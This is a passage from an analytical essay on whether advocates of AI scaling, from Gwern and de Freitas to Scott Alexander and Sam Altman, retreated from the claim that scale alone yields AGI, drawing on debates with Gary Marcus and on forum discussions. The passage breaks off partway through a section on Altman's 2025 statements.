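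Readers often took away the bolder message. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptic sets out "the enthusiast's argument" that GPT will lead to AGI and says that Gwern, among others, had made roughly the same argument. The sceptic allows that large language models might one day be subsystems of an AGI, which is closer to "a big part" than either side's tone suggests. A commentary that Marcus quotes in *Fortune* goes further than Gwern did. It uses "blessing of scale" to mean that adding computing power alone will produce a superintelligence able to beat all of humanity at every cognitive task. Gwern used the phrase for an observation about training networks, and treated general intelligence as a hypothesis supported by that observation.

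Gwern seems to have held this strong view fairly steadily afterwards while correcting details in public, so a critic would have trouble finding a retreat. In May 2022 he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had not bent and the benefits kept coming. He expected continual learning, the ability to keep learning after the original training, to be something that "just happens naturally" when a model trains on a live stream of data. He also expected at least one shift in methods that nobody had foreseen, and warned that "none of this is guaranteed" and that scaling might finally disappoint. He later marked his mistakes in the text, and considers the most important to be his prediction that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. According to his website, the introduction to an August 2024 interview with him still describes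 progress in deep learning as compute plus data plus trial and error.

### "The Game is Over!"

Two years after GPT-3, DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could control a robot arm, write poetry and perform hundreds of other tasks. A writer at The Next Web, a technology news site, was unimpressed and compared it to a console that stores 600 games. On 14 May 2022 de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web reprinted the whole thread in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*.

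The post continues with a list of what remained to be done. De Freitas wanted models that were:

- bigger;
- safer;
- more efficient in their use of computing power;
- faster at sampling, meaning at producing output;
- equipped with smarter memory;
- able to handle more modalities, such as images and sound;
- trained on innovative data (he put this in capitals);
- "on/offline", which probably refers to learning both from live interaction and from stored records.

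Only the first item is about size. In his next post he wrote that solving "these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI" and that research on them was needed. He gave the example of S4, then a fairly new design for processing long sequences. He added that the field did not need philosophy about symbols, because large networks could create and manipulate symbols without help. He ended by saying that Ilya Sutskever and Rich Sutton were right.

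De Freitas evidently used "scale" to mean more than enlarging a model. Otherwise his list, which includes "smarter memory", would contradict his slogan that the game is over. If "scale" covers everything on the list, the slogan means something like "the remaining problems are technical ones within the present approach". That is a strong claim that a sceptic such as Marcus can reasonably dispute, but it is still a middle claim, and more specific than usual because de Freitas named what was missing. How far it falls short of the bold claim depends mainly on "smarter memory", which could mean a small adjustment or an invention as important as the transformer.

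Readers disagreed about how literally to take de Freitas. The Next Web called "it's all about scale now" hard to misinterpret. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* said more cautiously that de Freitas "can be understood" to mean that scaling could lead Gato to general intelligence. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus named the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but immediately conceded that the name was "not entirely fair". De Freitas, Marcus said, knew perfectly well that making models bigger would not be enough, and he suggested that de Freitas had exaggerated to provoke. Later in the essay, though, Marcus called the second post a pure statement of that view.

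Marcus's later accounts left out more of de Freitas's qualifications. Later in 2022, Marcus's *What game over for the latest paradigm* summarised de Freitas as saying that AI needs no paradigm shift, only more data, more efficiencies and bigger servers. "No paradigm shift" is a fair reading of the thread, but the summary leaves out memory. In 2025 Marcus told *Fortune*'s readers that de Freitas had been sure one could reach AGI simply by adding data and chips. His quotation from de Freitas stops after "compute efficient", with "[etc]" in place of the other five items. A reader who had only the shortened version would naturally think de Freitas had claimed that scale alone is enough.

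De Freitas bears some responsibility for this, since he could have expected people to repeat his announcement that the game is over. But the list was in the same post as the slogan, before Marcus criticised him, which makes it a hedge from the start rather than a retreat. Marcus also reports that de Freitas never replied to him, so in that dispute there was no later, more modest answer to compare with the post.

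### The slogan on the T-shirt

"Scale is all you need" plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Researchers have reused the pattern so often that it has become a running joke, and Gwern wrote in 2022 that it increasingly looked as if simpler networks were "also all you need". Someone who repeats the phrase may believe it literally, but repeating it is poor evidence that they do.

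Ethan Caballero told the story of the shirt in The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, a podcast interview from the spring of 2022, when he was a master's student at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The host describes the shirt as a sweatshirt that also said AGI was coming. According to Caballero, a former Mila intern named Jordi Armengol-Estapé, who had become interested in scaling laws through him, made the shirt and sent him a picture, which Caballero posted. A colleague he calls Irina then had a batch made and sold them to raise money for "future scaling". Caballero joked that T-shirts were the ultimate funding model for supercomputers. Apparently more than ten of the shirts went to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

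More than three years later, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus wrote that the idea had been so popular "you can get it on a t-shirt". The shirt exists, but one intern's design and a small fundraiser don't show how many people believed the slogan, or in what sense.

Caballero's own views are clearer. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its arrival depended mostly on computing power. His median estimate was 2040, with a 10 per cent chance by about 2035. Asked who would win the race to predict video, he replied that "whoever has the best funding model for supercomputers" would win AGI, assuming every competitor had the nerve to put its money into one enormous training run. If money for computers decides the race, then ideas presumably don't, or at least every serious competitor already has them. This comes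 very close to the bold claim and is bolder than anything in de Freitas's list.

His more technical remarks are less confident. He distinguished "upstream" performance, which is the loss, from "downstream" performance on tasks people care about, and said that researchers mostly knew how to predict only upstream performance. Some properties, such as freedom from toxic language, might not improve steadily with size. He also expected text to run short. He cited estimates that an organisation could gather at most 500 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and thought developers would reach that limit sooner because of Chinchilla's finding that models should be trained on more data per parameter. YouTube offered far more material, but he expected developers to train on video differently, by having a network learn similar internal descriptions for frames that are close together in time. So by scaling as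 a route to AGI, he meant more than enlarging the language models of 2022.

I would therefore put Caballero between the top of the middle claims and the bold claim, with some uncertainty because he was speaking off the cuff. He was also a student giving his own forecast in a conversation that its host called gossip. Even a clear statement from him would be evidence only of his own view, not that of the companies he was discussing. He remarked that Google's research summary mentioned scaling so often that it "almost implies" the company had joined the bandwagon, but then added, "So I don't know."

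### Musk's deadline

Unlike these statements, Musk's forecast doesn't include a theory of how AGI will come about. Marcus quotes him as saying in 2024 that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist around the end of 2025. The quoted sentence doesn't mention scale, language models or whether new ideas are needed.

It was Marcus who linked Musk's forecast to the scaling hypothesis, writing that it "seemed to flow from the same premise." He has some grounds for this. He reports that in June 2024 Musk circulated a meme mocking the idea that deep learning would hit a wall. He also reports that Musk promoted Grok 3, a model from his company xAI that used fifteen times the computing power of its predecessor, as the smartest AI on earth. This suggests that Musk expected a great deal from larger models. It doesn't show that he thought they would be enough, since someone who expected a new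 training method to arrive in 2025 could have made the same forecast.

Musk's forecast does not belong among the claims that scaling will produce general intelligence, because he predicted only when something like it would exist. To use the forecast for the first condition, a critic would need another statement in which Musk explains how he expected that to happen. A critic can still hold him to the date and to the word "smarter", and can count a missed deadline against his judgement about timing.

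### Readers argue over whether a group can retreat

Caballero comes closest to asserting the bold claim for language models, and Gwern comes closest for neural networks in general. A critic might reply that the charge is against the movement rather than individuals, because the whole movement benefits when some advocates make the bold claim and others defend the modest one. The usual objection is that people who disagree with one another are not retreating from the bold claim to the modest one.

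Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, had a similar argument in May 2026 about the risk from AI rather than scaling, under a post about whether AI progress might stall before it reached AGI. A commenter called ascend complained of a "constant motte-and-bailey" between the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely but still likely enough to be worth preventing and the claim that it is highly or even overwhelmingly likely. Ascend wrote that rationalists, the online community around blogs such as Alexander's, often put the chance at perhaps 10 or 25 per cent and call that too high. Yet, ascend objected, people interrupt discussions of politics with the coming superintelligence, move money from starving children to AI research, and tell people to give up artistic projects that AI will make pointless. Ascend argued that someone who really believed in a 25 per cent chance of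 catastrophe would also live with the 75 per cent chance of no catastrophe in mind.

Another commenter, Dweomite, gave two main replies. The first was that a large, loosely defined group such as "rationalists" has no single number that all its members believe, so one member can argue for 10 per cent and another for 90 without contradiction. The second was that if 10 per cent is enough to justify a policy, a person who believes 90 can legitimately argue for "at least 10". People often argue from premises weaker than their own beliefs because such premises are easier to defend and still sufficient. Dweomite accepted that some people probably do argue for 10 per cent and then recommend things that only 90 per cent could justify, but said that reading two people in separate discussions doesn't show that either of them did so.

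Another commenter suspected that ascend had mixed up two probabilities, since a person can put the chance of doom at 25 per cent and the chance of AGI above 90 per cent.

Ascend, exasperated, asked how Dweomite's replies were not "a fully general response to the whole concept of motte-and-bailey", since one could always say that different people held the two positions, or that someone was arguing from a weaker premise for strategic reasons. Alexander had once criticised the way activists used the word "privilege", and ascend thought Dweomite's replies would excuse those activists equally well. In a footnote, ascend argued that supporting a movement's moderates can work as support for its bolder members when the moderates don't reliably repudiate them or separate themselves from them.

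A third participant agreed that the reply was fully general, but said it worked here because ascend was misusing the concept. On this view, the criticism of "privilege" would hold without the motte-and-bailey metaphor, but the criticism of AI-risk advocates holds only if the risk is low. If the risk is high, it is sensible to act as though it is. Ascend answered that slippery arguments are objectionable even when their conclusion is true. I think ascend is right, for the same reason that a sound motte-and-bailey charge against an advocate of scaling would not settle whether the bold claim is true.

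### What carries over to scaling

The point about different people applies here with little change. Gwern wrote in the 2020 essay that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. Two years later he still called scaling a minority paradigm. At the end of 2025 Marcus called "scale is all you need" the dominant view of the previous half decade. Each man had some reason to think he was outnumbered, but neither offered a survey to support his account of what most people believed.

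Marcus's own earlier posts are evidence that researchers did not share a single view of scaling. He quoted with approval Murray Shanahan, another DeepMind researcher, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, also from 2022, Marcus pointed to a paper whose 442 authors had all signed a conclusion calling for "new approaches, rather than scale alone". A critic who contrasts de Freitas's slogan with a cautious sentence from one of those 442 authors has found a disagreement among researchers rather than a motte-and-bailey.

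Dweomite's defence of weaker premises applies only partly to scaling. In the debate about risk, the weaker premise supports the same conclusion as the stronger one, because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may be enough to justify a treaty. The modest claim about scaling is also enough for some conclusions. A company that wants to train a larger model because customers will pay for a better one can argue from falling loss and rising test scores, without appealing to AGI. But if it is asking for money on the promise of AGI, the modest claim supports a different conclusion from the one the company needs.

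An advocate could repair the argument by using probabilities. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and AGI would be worth $2 trillion to its investors. A 10 per cent chance of success is then worth $200 billion on average, twice the cost, so an advocate who privately believes the chance is 90 per cent can honestly argue only that it is at least 10. But this has to be the probability that the project will reach AGI, which can't be read off a smooth loss curve. An advocate can consistently be 95 per cent confident that the next model will have a lower loss and 10 per cent confident that larger models will suffice for AGI, but would be wrong to give the 95 per cent figure in answer to a question about AGI.

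This also seems to answer ascend's complaint. Dweomite's replies would excuse every charge only if they were always true, and a critic can check whether they are. The reply about different people fails when the same person made both statements, and the reply about weaker premises fails when the weaker premise doesn't support what the person went on to recommend. Alexander's quack doctor, who sells a cancer cure and defends it as comfort, can use neither reply. Ascend's grievance is real, since the replies are easy to make and hard to rebut. But the critic is making the accusation, so it seems fair that the critic should have to rebut them.

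Ascend's rule about repudiation is harder to apply. People who study scaling laws can't reasonably be expected to disown every excited post about AGI, because there are too many to keep up with. But silence can be significant when a person has the standing to correct a claim and gains from not correcting it. If a researcher's salary depends on investors' belief in AGI, and the researcher hears a colleague use the researcher's own loss curves to promise it, the researcher has more reason to speak up than a stranger does. Shanahan's public disagreement shows that a researcher could do so.

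### When a group counts as one party

Shackel allows a charge against people who have declared their adherence to the same doctrine, even if no single person both asserted the bold claim and retreated to the modest one. A charge of this kind against advocates of scaling would require an identifiable doctrine, such as a signed manifesto, and a record of its adherents defending it in the modest form. A slogan that its users understand in several ways hardly qualifies as such a doctrine, and people don't declare a belief in it by buying a shirt with the slogan on it.

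An organisation is the clearest case, because it is one party even when several people speak for it. Suppose a company's chief executive tells investors that its next, larger model will reach AGI. When a journalist challenges the promise, the chief scientist replies on the company's website that loss has fallen smoothly with computing power for years. Nobody withdraws the promise, and the chief executive repeats it when the company next raises money. The chief scientist may believe only the claim about loss and may have done nothing dishonest, and the chief executive may never have discussed loss curves. But the company made the promise, published a reply that didn't defend it, and then relied on it again.

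The charge is fair only if both people were speaking for the company and the reply was meant to answer that particular challenge. Open disagreement inside the company would weaken the case, since outsiders could then see that the company had no settled view.

DeepMind in May 2022 does not meet this test. De Freitas began his post with "My opinion", and Shanahan, at the same company, publicly disagreed with him about Gato. The Next Web noted that DeepMind had called Gato a "generalist" system and had not claimed it was capable of general intelligence. A critic could quote the post against de Freitas's own other statements, but it would be unfair to treat it as a promise by DeepMind.

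Charges against "the industry" are much less specific. Marcus writes in *Fortune* that virtually all of the generative AI industry rests on the presumption that scale will produce AGI. He also quotes Stanford's natural language processing group, which described the 2023 strategy of "OpenAI, Anthropic, etc." as a belief that simply scaling up would get them to AGI or beyond. That wording is the Stanford group's, and "etc." doesn't specify who else is supposed to have held the belief. Competing companies aren't responsible for one another's statements, so a promise by one and a modest defence by another can't be combined into a motte-and-bailey charge. Chief executives such as Sam Altman do speak for their companies, so a critic who wants to charge a laboratory should begin with what its own leaders said.

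## Three written exchanges examined

Slogans and forecasts can show that someone made the bold claim, but only an advocate's reply to a critic of that claim can show a retreat from it. Three written debates from 2022 and 2023 went on long enough to check for such a retreat.

### Marcus and Alexander, June 2022

The first exchange grew out of a bet. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had popularised the term "motte-and-bailey", had been trying to make stained-glass designs with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It made silly mistakes, and he expected a few months of research to fix most of them. A reader called Vitor thought the mistakes showed that such programs lack an internal model of the world, and the two agreed to bet on it. In *My Bet*, Alexander defended his side by revisiting Gary Marcus's complaints about language models.

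In January 2020 Marcus had published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. For example, when told that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on the newest OpenAI model he could use, which he described as an advanced version of GPT-3. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks. One doubtful answer was that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish. Alexander thought this was a fair guess, because Americans don't usually tell one another that they are fluent in English.

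He then gave the newer model six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from an August 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The newer model had the person take a sip to check the taste. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of six, with the half mark for an answer in which a lawyer decides to wear a bathing suit to court but knows that this is not normal court attire.

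Alexander concluded that each failure Marcus found had disappeared in the next model, within a year or two. He expected DALL-E's failures to disappear too, in a successor that was much bigger but "otherwise basically no different". He also stressed that none of this proved Marcus wrong. Programmers could have patched ELIZA, an early chatbot, one complaint at a time without bringing it closer to real intelligence, and GPT might also be a scientific revolution away from it.

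Marcus replied almost at once in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He summarised Alexander as arguing that the models keep getting better and that, if this continues, "AGI will be here soon enough". Marcus added the forecast about AGI himself, as Alexander had made none. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that several of his examples no longer worked. But he had described general weaknesses, in areas such as physical and social reasoning, and he saw no sign that a larger model had overcome any of them. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, provided it had basically the same design and more data.

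Davis also noted that Alexander had retested only prompts the older model failed, so he could detect improvement but not backsliding. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and chance alone decides which ones. The second model will get about 24 of the first one's 40 failures right, which looks like great progress, but it will also fail about 24 questions that the first one got right. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found fewer wacky answers and some new successes, but also some backsliding. The overall gain was much smaller than Alexander's score suggested.

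Neither man made much of how the newer model was made. The full title of Alexander's post credits size with solving the flubs, and he called the newer model bigger. But Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made mainly by training GPT-3 further on people's feedback rather than by enlarging it. So although the retest was decent evidence that the next model would do better, it did little to show that size was the reason.

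### Alexander's second post

Alexander turned down the bet on GPT-4 because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many problems. He also wrote that the main point of his first post had been to expect "certain particular minor problems with DALL-E" to go away with the next update. This is the nearest thing to a retreat in the exchange, since the first post had ranged well beyond DALL-E, and one of its headings advised anyone unhappy with an AI's performance to wait a year or two. But he went straight on to what he called a more substantive disagreement, where he defended a bolder position than anything in his first post.

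Alexander compared the models with the brain. He put GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 at about 100 billion and the human brain at 100 trillion, and he called the last figure the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to compare a brain with a neural network. By these figures, GPT-2, which reasoned badly, was 100,000 times smaller than a brain, and GPT-3, which reasoned noticeably better, was 1,000 times smaller. Alexander couldn't see how Marcus concluded from this trend that nothing of the kind would ever match a brain. He added that he did not want to "definitively assert" that a brain-sized GPT would reason as well as a person.

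Alexander called his view "a version of the scaling hypothesis: GPT-like AIs get better with scale." This is the modest claim, but Gwern had used the same name two years earlier for a theory of general intelligence. Alexander then imagined a perfect test of human reasoning on which GPT-2 scored 20 per cent and GPT-3 scored 40, and asked why some later GPT shouldn't score 100. He put the burden on Marcus to rule this out. A hasty reader might infer the bold claim from the modest one here, but scores that have always risen may still level off at 70.

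Alexander's own numbers show that he didn't make that inference. He ended with five forecasts, and Marcus went through them in a second reply:

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Called "deep learning based" too vague |
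| The first AGI will descend in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3 | 90% | Called "descendant" too soft |
| It will also need no paradigm shift centred on deliberately adding symbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

(Marcus stated the last two the other way round, as an 80 per cent chance that AI will need symbol manipulation and a 90 per cent chance that it will need some shift.)

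Alexander gave the last forecast, the one closest to the bold claim, a 40 per cent chance of being true. Even that overstates his confidence in the bold claim, because he allowed for whatever minimum a model needs to handle more than short pieces of text, such as sensors and larger attention windows. He also allowed the first AGI to differ from the models of 2022 roughly as much as those differed from the AI of 2015. The transformer dates from 2017, so an equally important invention might have been consistent with his "no paradigm shift". He said he was close to 50-50 on the underlying theory that networks start to model the world once they are big enough.

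Marcus's main complaint was that Alexander had misrepresented him. In the post as Marcus quoted it, Alexander attributed to him the claim that GPT's failures "prove" purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus answered that he would never claim proof. He argued that because the scaling hypothesis had received a bigger budget than all but a handful of projects in history, the failures of large systems were "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. He seems to have been right about the wording. Alexander apparently changed the post, which now has "provide evidence" and "shown" where Marcus quoted "prove" and "proven". They still disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Alexander thought the failures of networks far smaller than a brain were little guide to how bigger ones would do, whereas Marcus thought an idea with so much money behind it should have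 done better by then.

Alexander held a middle claim throughout and gave something near the bold claim a substantial probability, though less than half. The charge fails on the first condition because he never asserted the bold claim. It also fails on the second because he became more specific and, if anything, bolder under pressure from Marcus. He returned to the question of new paradigms in 2026, but his 2022 forecasts had already allowed for them. A critic can still fairly object that he used "scaling hypothesis" for a much weaker claim than many readers associate with the term.

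### How later models did on the prompts

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), reported that the model answered all fifteen prompts correctly. The tester added nothing to the prompts except a request for short answers. A later post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, makes the weaker claim that GPT-4 got most of them right.

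Commenters on the 2023 post suspected that the model had seen the prompts before. Marcus had warned against testing GPT on well-known examples word for word, since they are almost certainly in the training data. One commenter had rephrased a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the published discussions contained GPT-3's bad answers rather than better ones, so a model trained on them wouldn't obviously learn the right answers.

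A defender of Marcus replied that his claim was about classes of problems, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of objects, and that fixing particular examples didn't refute it. Someone answered that it should then be possible to use those classes to build a benchmark that models keep failing year after year. This seems the right demand to make of Marcus, because a class that only ever consists of the latest failures can't be evidence against any model.

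Alexander was right about the flubs, and he later declared that he had won his bet with Vitor too. Neither result settles anything about the bold claim. Marcus had said he would post a video admitting he was wrong about that claim if GPT-10 were "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", and could read novels, watch films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh. Ruling out extra bells and whistles makes this a fair test of the bold claim, but also a hard one to run, because OpenAI had begun adding further kinds of training by the time the bet was a day old.

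### Skalse and his commenters, 2023

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) for LessWrong, an online forum, because he thought few people in AI safety knew the case against scaling. He was collecting arguments rather than giving his own opinion, and said he didn't consider any of them a strong refutation.

Skalse called the opposing view "scaling is all you need" and defined it as the belief that researchers can reach AGI "by more or less simply scaling up existing methods". In its strictest version, enlarging transformers would be enough. But he said his arguments would still apply if the design changed somewhat, "and even if some extra thing would be needed". His label therefore covers both the bold claim and the upper part of the middle range.

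Skalse also had to supply the argument for the view, and he didn't attribute it to anyone. The argument is that a system that could predict the next word well enough could answer any question as well as a person, which would require general intelligence. Language models get steadily better at predicting the next word as they grow, so if developers keep enlarging them, they will reach AGI. Skalse immediately noticed a problem, which is that even GPT-1 was already better than people at guessing the next word. The argument therefore needs a further premise, either that the limit of the models' improvement lies far above human performance, or that a model approaching that limit would develop internal machinery for every kind of intelligent behaviour.

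Skalse answered the first repair by imagining a program that stores all its training text in a lookup table and continues any passage with whatever followed it most often. With enough text and storage, its predictions would also become as good as possible. Nobody thinks this is a practical way to build AGI, because the table would need impossible amounts of data. The argument therefore also needs language models to reach that level with an amount of text and computing power that developers can obtain, and Skalse thought it unclear whether they would.

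He gave several examples of methods that improve steadily and then stop short. A ladder gets higher in proportion to the material used, but nobody will reach the moon by building a longer one. Decision trees, a simple kind of learning program, can correctly classify 45 per cent of the pictures in a standard test set but cannot reach 99 per cent. His other arguments concerned language models themselves. GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't find its way through a small maze described in words, which suggested that it had memorised a lot of chess rather than learned to search. And a model that keeps training on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

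The commenters disputed many of these points, but hardly any defended the view Skalse had defined. One said the question was out of date because the leading companies were no longer just scaling, and that InstructGPT and ChatGPT had come from well-chosen training data rather than greater size. Skalse replied that he would still count both as mostly big transformers with fairly minor additions. The commenter answered that these minor additions had evidently produced huge gains. Skalse agreed, and said he wanted to know whether AGI still needed theoretical breakthroughs that nobody could foresee.

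This disagreement was partly about what counts as "scaling". Each man could describe the same product to suit his side, either as a big transformer or as proof that companies had moved on from scaling. Nothing in the thread suggests that the commenter had ever believed size to be enough, so it would be unfair to call his answer a retreat. He did openly withdraw one claim, that ChatGPT could multiply two four-digit numbers by reasoning in words. Another reader asked it for 1024 times 2047 and got an answer that was far off. The commenter then tried again and admitted that it no longer gave him correct results.

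Another commenter came nearest to defending the bold claim, and tested each of Skalse's arguments by applying it to people. Humans forget things, and a good chess player can't fold a protein even after hearing the rules, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Skalse replied that brains are not blank networks trained by the same method, so a limit on one needn't be a limit on the other. The commenter also defended the idea Skalse found murkiest, using an argument close to the compression hypothesis, and added that one could chain a model's reasoning steps together to do science.

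Skalse thought that hardly anyone would expect AGI from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, however big it grew. The commenter found even AGI from a random forest "pretty plausible", though less likely than from neural networks. This was the boldest remark in the thread, and it was made in reply to a direct challenge. But the commenter was judging how much Skalse's arguments should change a reader's mind, and calling something plausible is weaker than saying that larger models will be enough. Nobody in the discussion asserted the bold claim in its strict form.

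The last commenter, who expected AGI very soon, wrote that "pure strong scaling was never what I expected", and instead expected fairly strong scaling together with a wider range of algorithms. A critic may well distrust the word "never", since someone retreating from an earlier position would also write it. But to show a retreat, the critic would need an earlier statement by the same person, and the thread doesn't contain one.

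### Pinker and Aaronson separate two questions

In June 2022 Marcus, Davis and Alexander were also arguing by email with a wider group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist about to spend a year at OpenAI. Late that month Aaronson posted *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) on his blog, which contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's answer.

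Pinker began by separating two questions. The first, from cognitive science, is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The second, from engineering, is whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI, or whether developers need different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge that a program can reason over. He accepted that the questions are related, but a machine can match a natural ability while working quite differently, as aeroplanes do.

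Pinker answered no to the first question. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children need only about three years to talk well. Children also need people and surroundings to make sense of what they hear, and their baby talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. Pinker regarded the tests by Marcus and Davis as experiments on this question. It didn't bother him that the two kept finding new failures after developers had fixed the old ones, because he thought scientists should devise new tests as theories improve.

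Separating the question of how minds work from the question of what larger models can do blocks an easy switch between the two. Alexander had defended the prospects of larger models partly by pointing out that a five-year-old scored only a little better than GPT-3 on Marcus's questions, 73 per cent to 63. That is interesting evidence about minds, but it doesn't show what a larger model will be able to do. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that scaling can't work because no child learns by predicting half a trillion words. Once the questions are separated, a success or failure on Marcus's prompts has to count towards one or the other, and neither side can lose an argument about engineering and then claim to have been discussing psychology.

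Aaronson accepted the distinction and didn't claim to know the answer to the engineering question, writing that "no one does". He thought one could consistently hold that all progress so far, including larger language models, had covered none of the distance to superintelligence. He expected the answer to become much clearer by 2030, as developers "further scaled and tweaked" the models. He therefore had no bold claim to retreat from. He also noticed that Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

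Despite this separation, the debate moved away from scaling. Pinker thought the engineering question was ill-conceived because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless. In his view, intelligence is always the ability to reach some goal in some environment, so there are as many kinds as there are goals and environments. Aaronson answered with a thought experiment in which an AI thinks like Albert Einstein but a thousand times faster, and most of what followed was about Einstein. Pinker objected that speed helps little in searching the vast space of possible theories. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo" because they had already assumed that the AI was as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through that space.

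Some readers were impatient. One asked what the two sides disagreed about. Another found Pinker's objection boring and wanted to know whether a larger model with GPT's design and a reasonable amount of data could solve new problems in mathematics. This reader doubted it, and said that the "AI scaling is everything" people had failed to make their case. The computer scientist Boaz Barak returned to the slow gains and high costs of scale, and pointed out that a model a hundred times bigger would cost 10,000 times as much to train. Barak also offered the kind of usable definition that Pinker had said was missing. He proposed a system that could do the work of an above-average employee in 80 per cent of professions, which would at least let people tell whether the bold claim had come true.

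The nearest thing to a motte-and-bailey charge in this debate was against Pinker, the sceptic. Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* records that in July Pinker explained that he hadn't meant the word "superintelligence" was meaningless when he called it incoherent. People could define it and would recognise it if they saw it, as they would recognise Superman, but they almost certainly never would see it. Aaronson called this "a big departure" from his earlier understanding, which was that Pinker denied people could even recognise superintelligence.

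Pinker's explanation reads differently from his first essay, which dismissed general intelligence as a concept. But his new claim that nobody will ever meet a superintelligence is no safer, because meeting one would disprove it, whereas no machine could disprove the claim that the concept makes no sense.

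## What laboratory leaders said before and after 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said both that language models need another breakthrough to become generally intelligent and that his company knows how to build AGI. His words carry more weight than a forum comment or a student's podcast interview because OpenAI raises money on its plans. Marcus calls him "a huge proponent" of the view that scale is all you need and says Altman bet the entire company on it. The dates and wording of Altman's statements support only part of that description.

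### From a missing breakthrough to a known method

Altman spoke at Cambridge on 1 November 2023, according to the Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way*. Students asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* quotes him as replying, "I think we need another breakthrough." He said OpenAI would continue with its current approach, whose peak was still "pretty far away". He allowed that perhaps everything else would emerge if developers pushed the models to extremes, but within reason, he didn't think the models would gain something he considered critical to general intelligence.

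He then said, "Let's use the word superintelligence now," and argued that a system worthy of that name must be able to discover new physics. He said that training a model to clone human behaviour and text wouldn't get there. This part of his answer was about superintelligence, a more demanding standard than AGI, so a later claim about AGI needn't contradict it.

Marcus restated Altman's answer on Twitter as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", the title of his own 2022 essay. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, took the answer to mean that scaling language models was giving diminishing returns. Both versions are more pessimistic than what Altman said, since he still expected much more progress, but he did reject the bold claim he was asked about.

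Nearly eleven months later, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) gave a simple explanation for all recent progress: deep learning had worked, it "got predictably better with scale", and people kept putting more resources into it. He added, "That's really it." He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" and that the path ahead was "paved with compute, energy, and human will". This time he didn't mention a missing breakthrough.

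This is the nearest Altman came in writing to saying that scale is enough. But he was explaining how humanity had already got to "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". About the future, he wrote that there were "a lot of details we still have to figure out" and that "we will solve the remaining problems". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) summarised him as saying that OpenAI's strategy of scaling up would continue to work. That is a fair summary, and it is not far from the modest claim. If the "details" include the breakthrough he had asked for at Cambridge, he had come to think it much less difficult, but the essay is too vague to show whether they do.

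Altman (2025) wrote on his blog in January that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." TIME reported the claim alongside the company's traditional definition of AGI, which Caballero also used: a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations, because teasers from OpenAI employees had led some fans to think AGI already existed. The two statements are consistent, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't yet built.

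Altman's January 2025 statement comes close to the part of the bold claim that no further major idea is needed, since someone who knows how to build AGI presumably needs none. But he didn't say there that enlarging language models is enough. In the same post he wrote that OpenAI had moved into "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", meaning models trained to work through a problem before answering. He may have thought this was the missing breakthrough, which would make his 2023 and 2025 statements consistent, although he didn't draw the connection himself.

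### "Intelligence" in place of loss

In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, about the economics of AI. The first was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In symbols, with a constant a that he doesn't specify:

I ≈ a × log R

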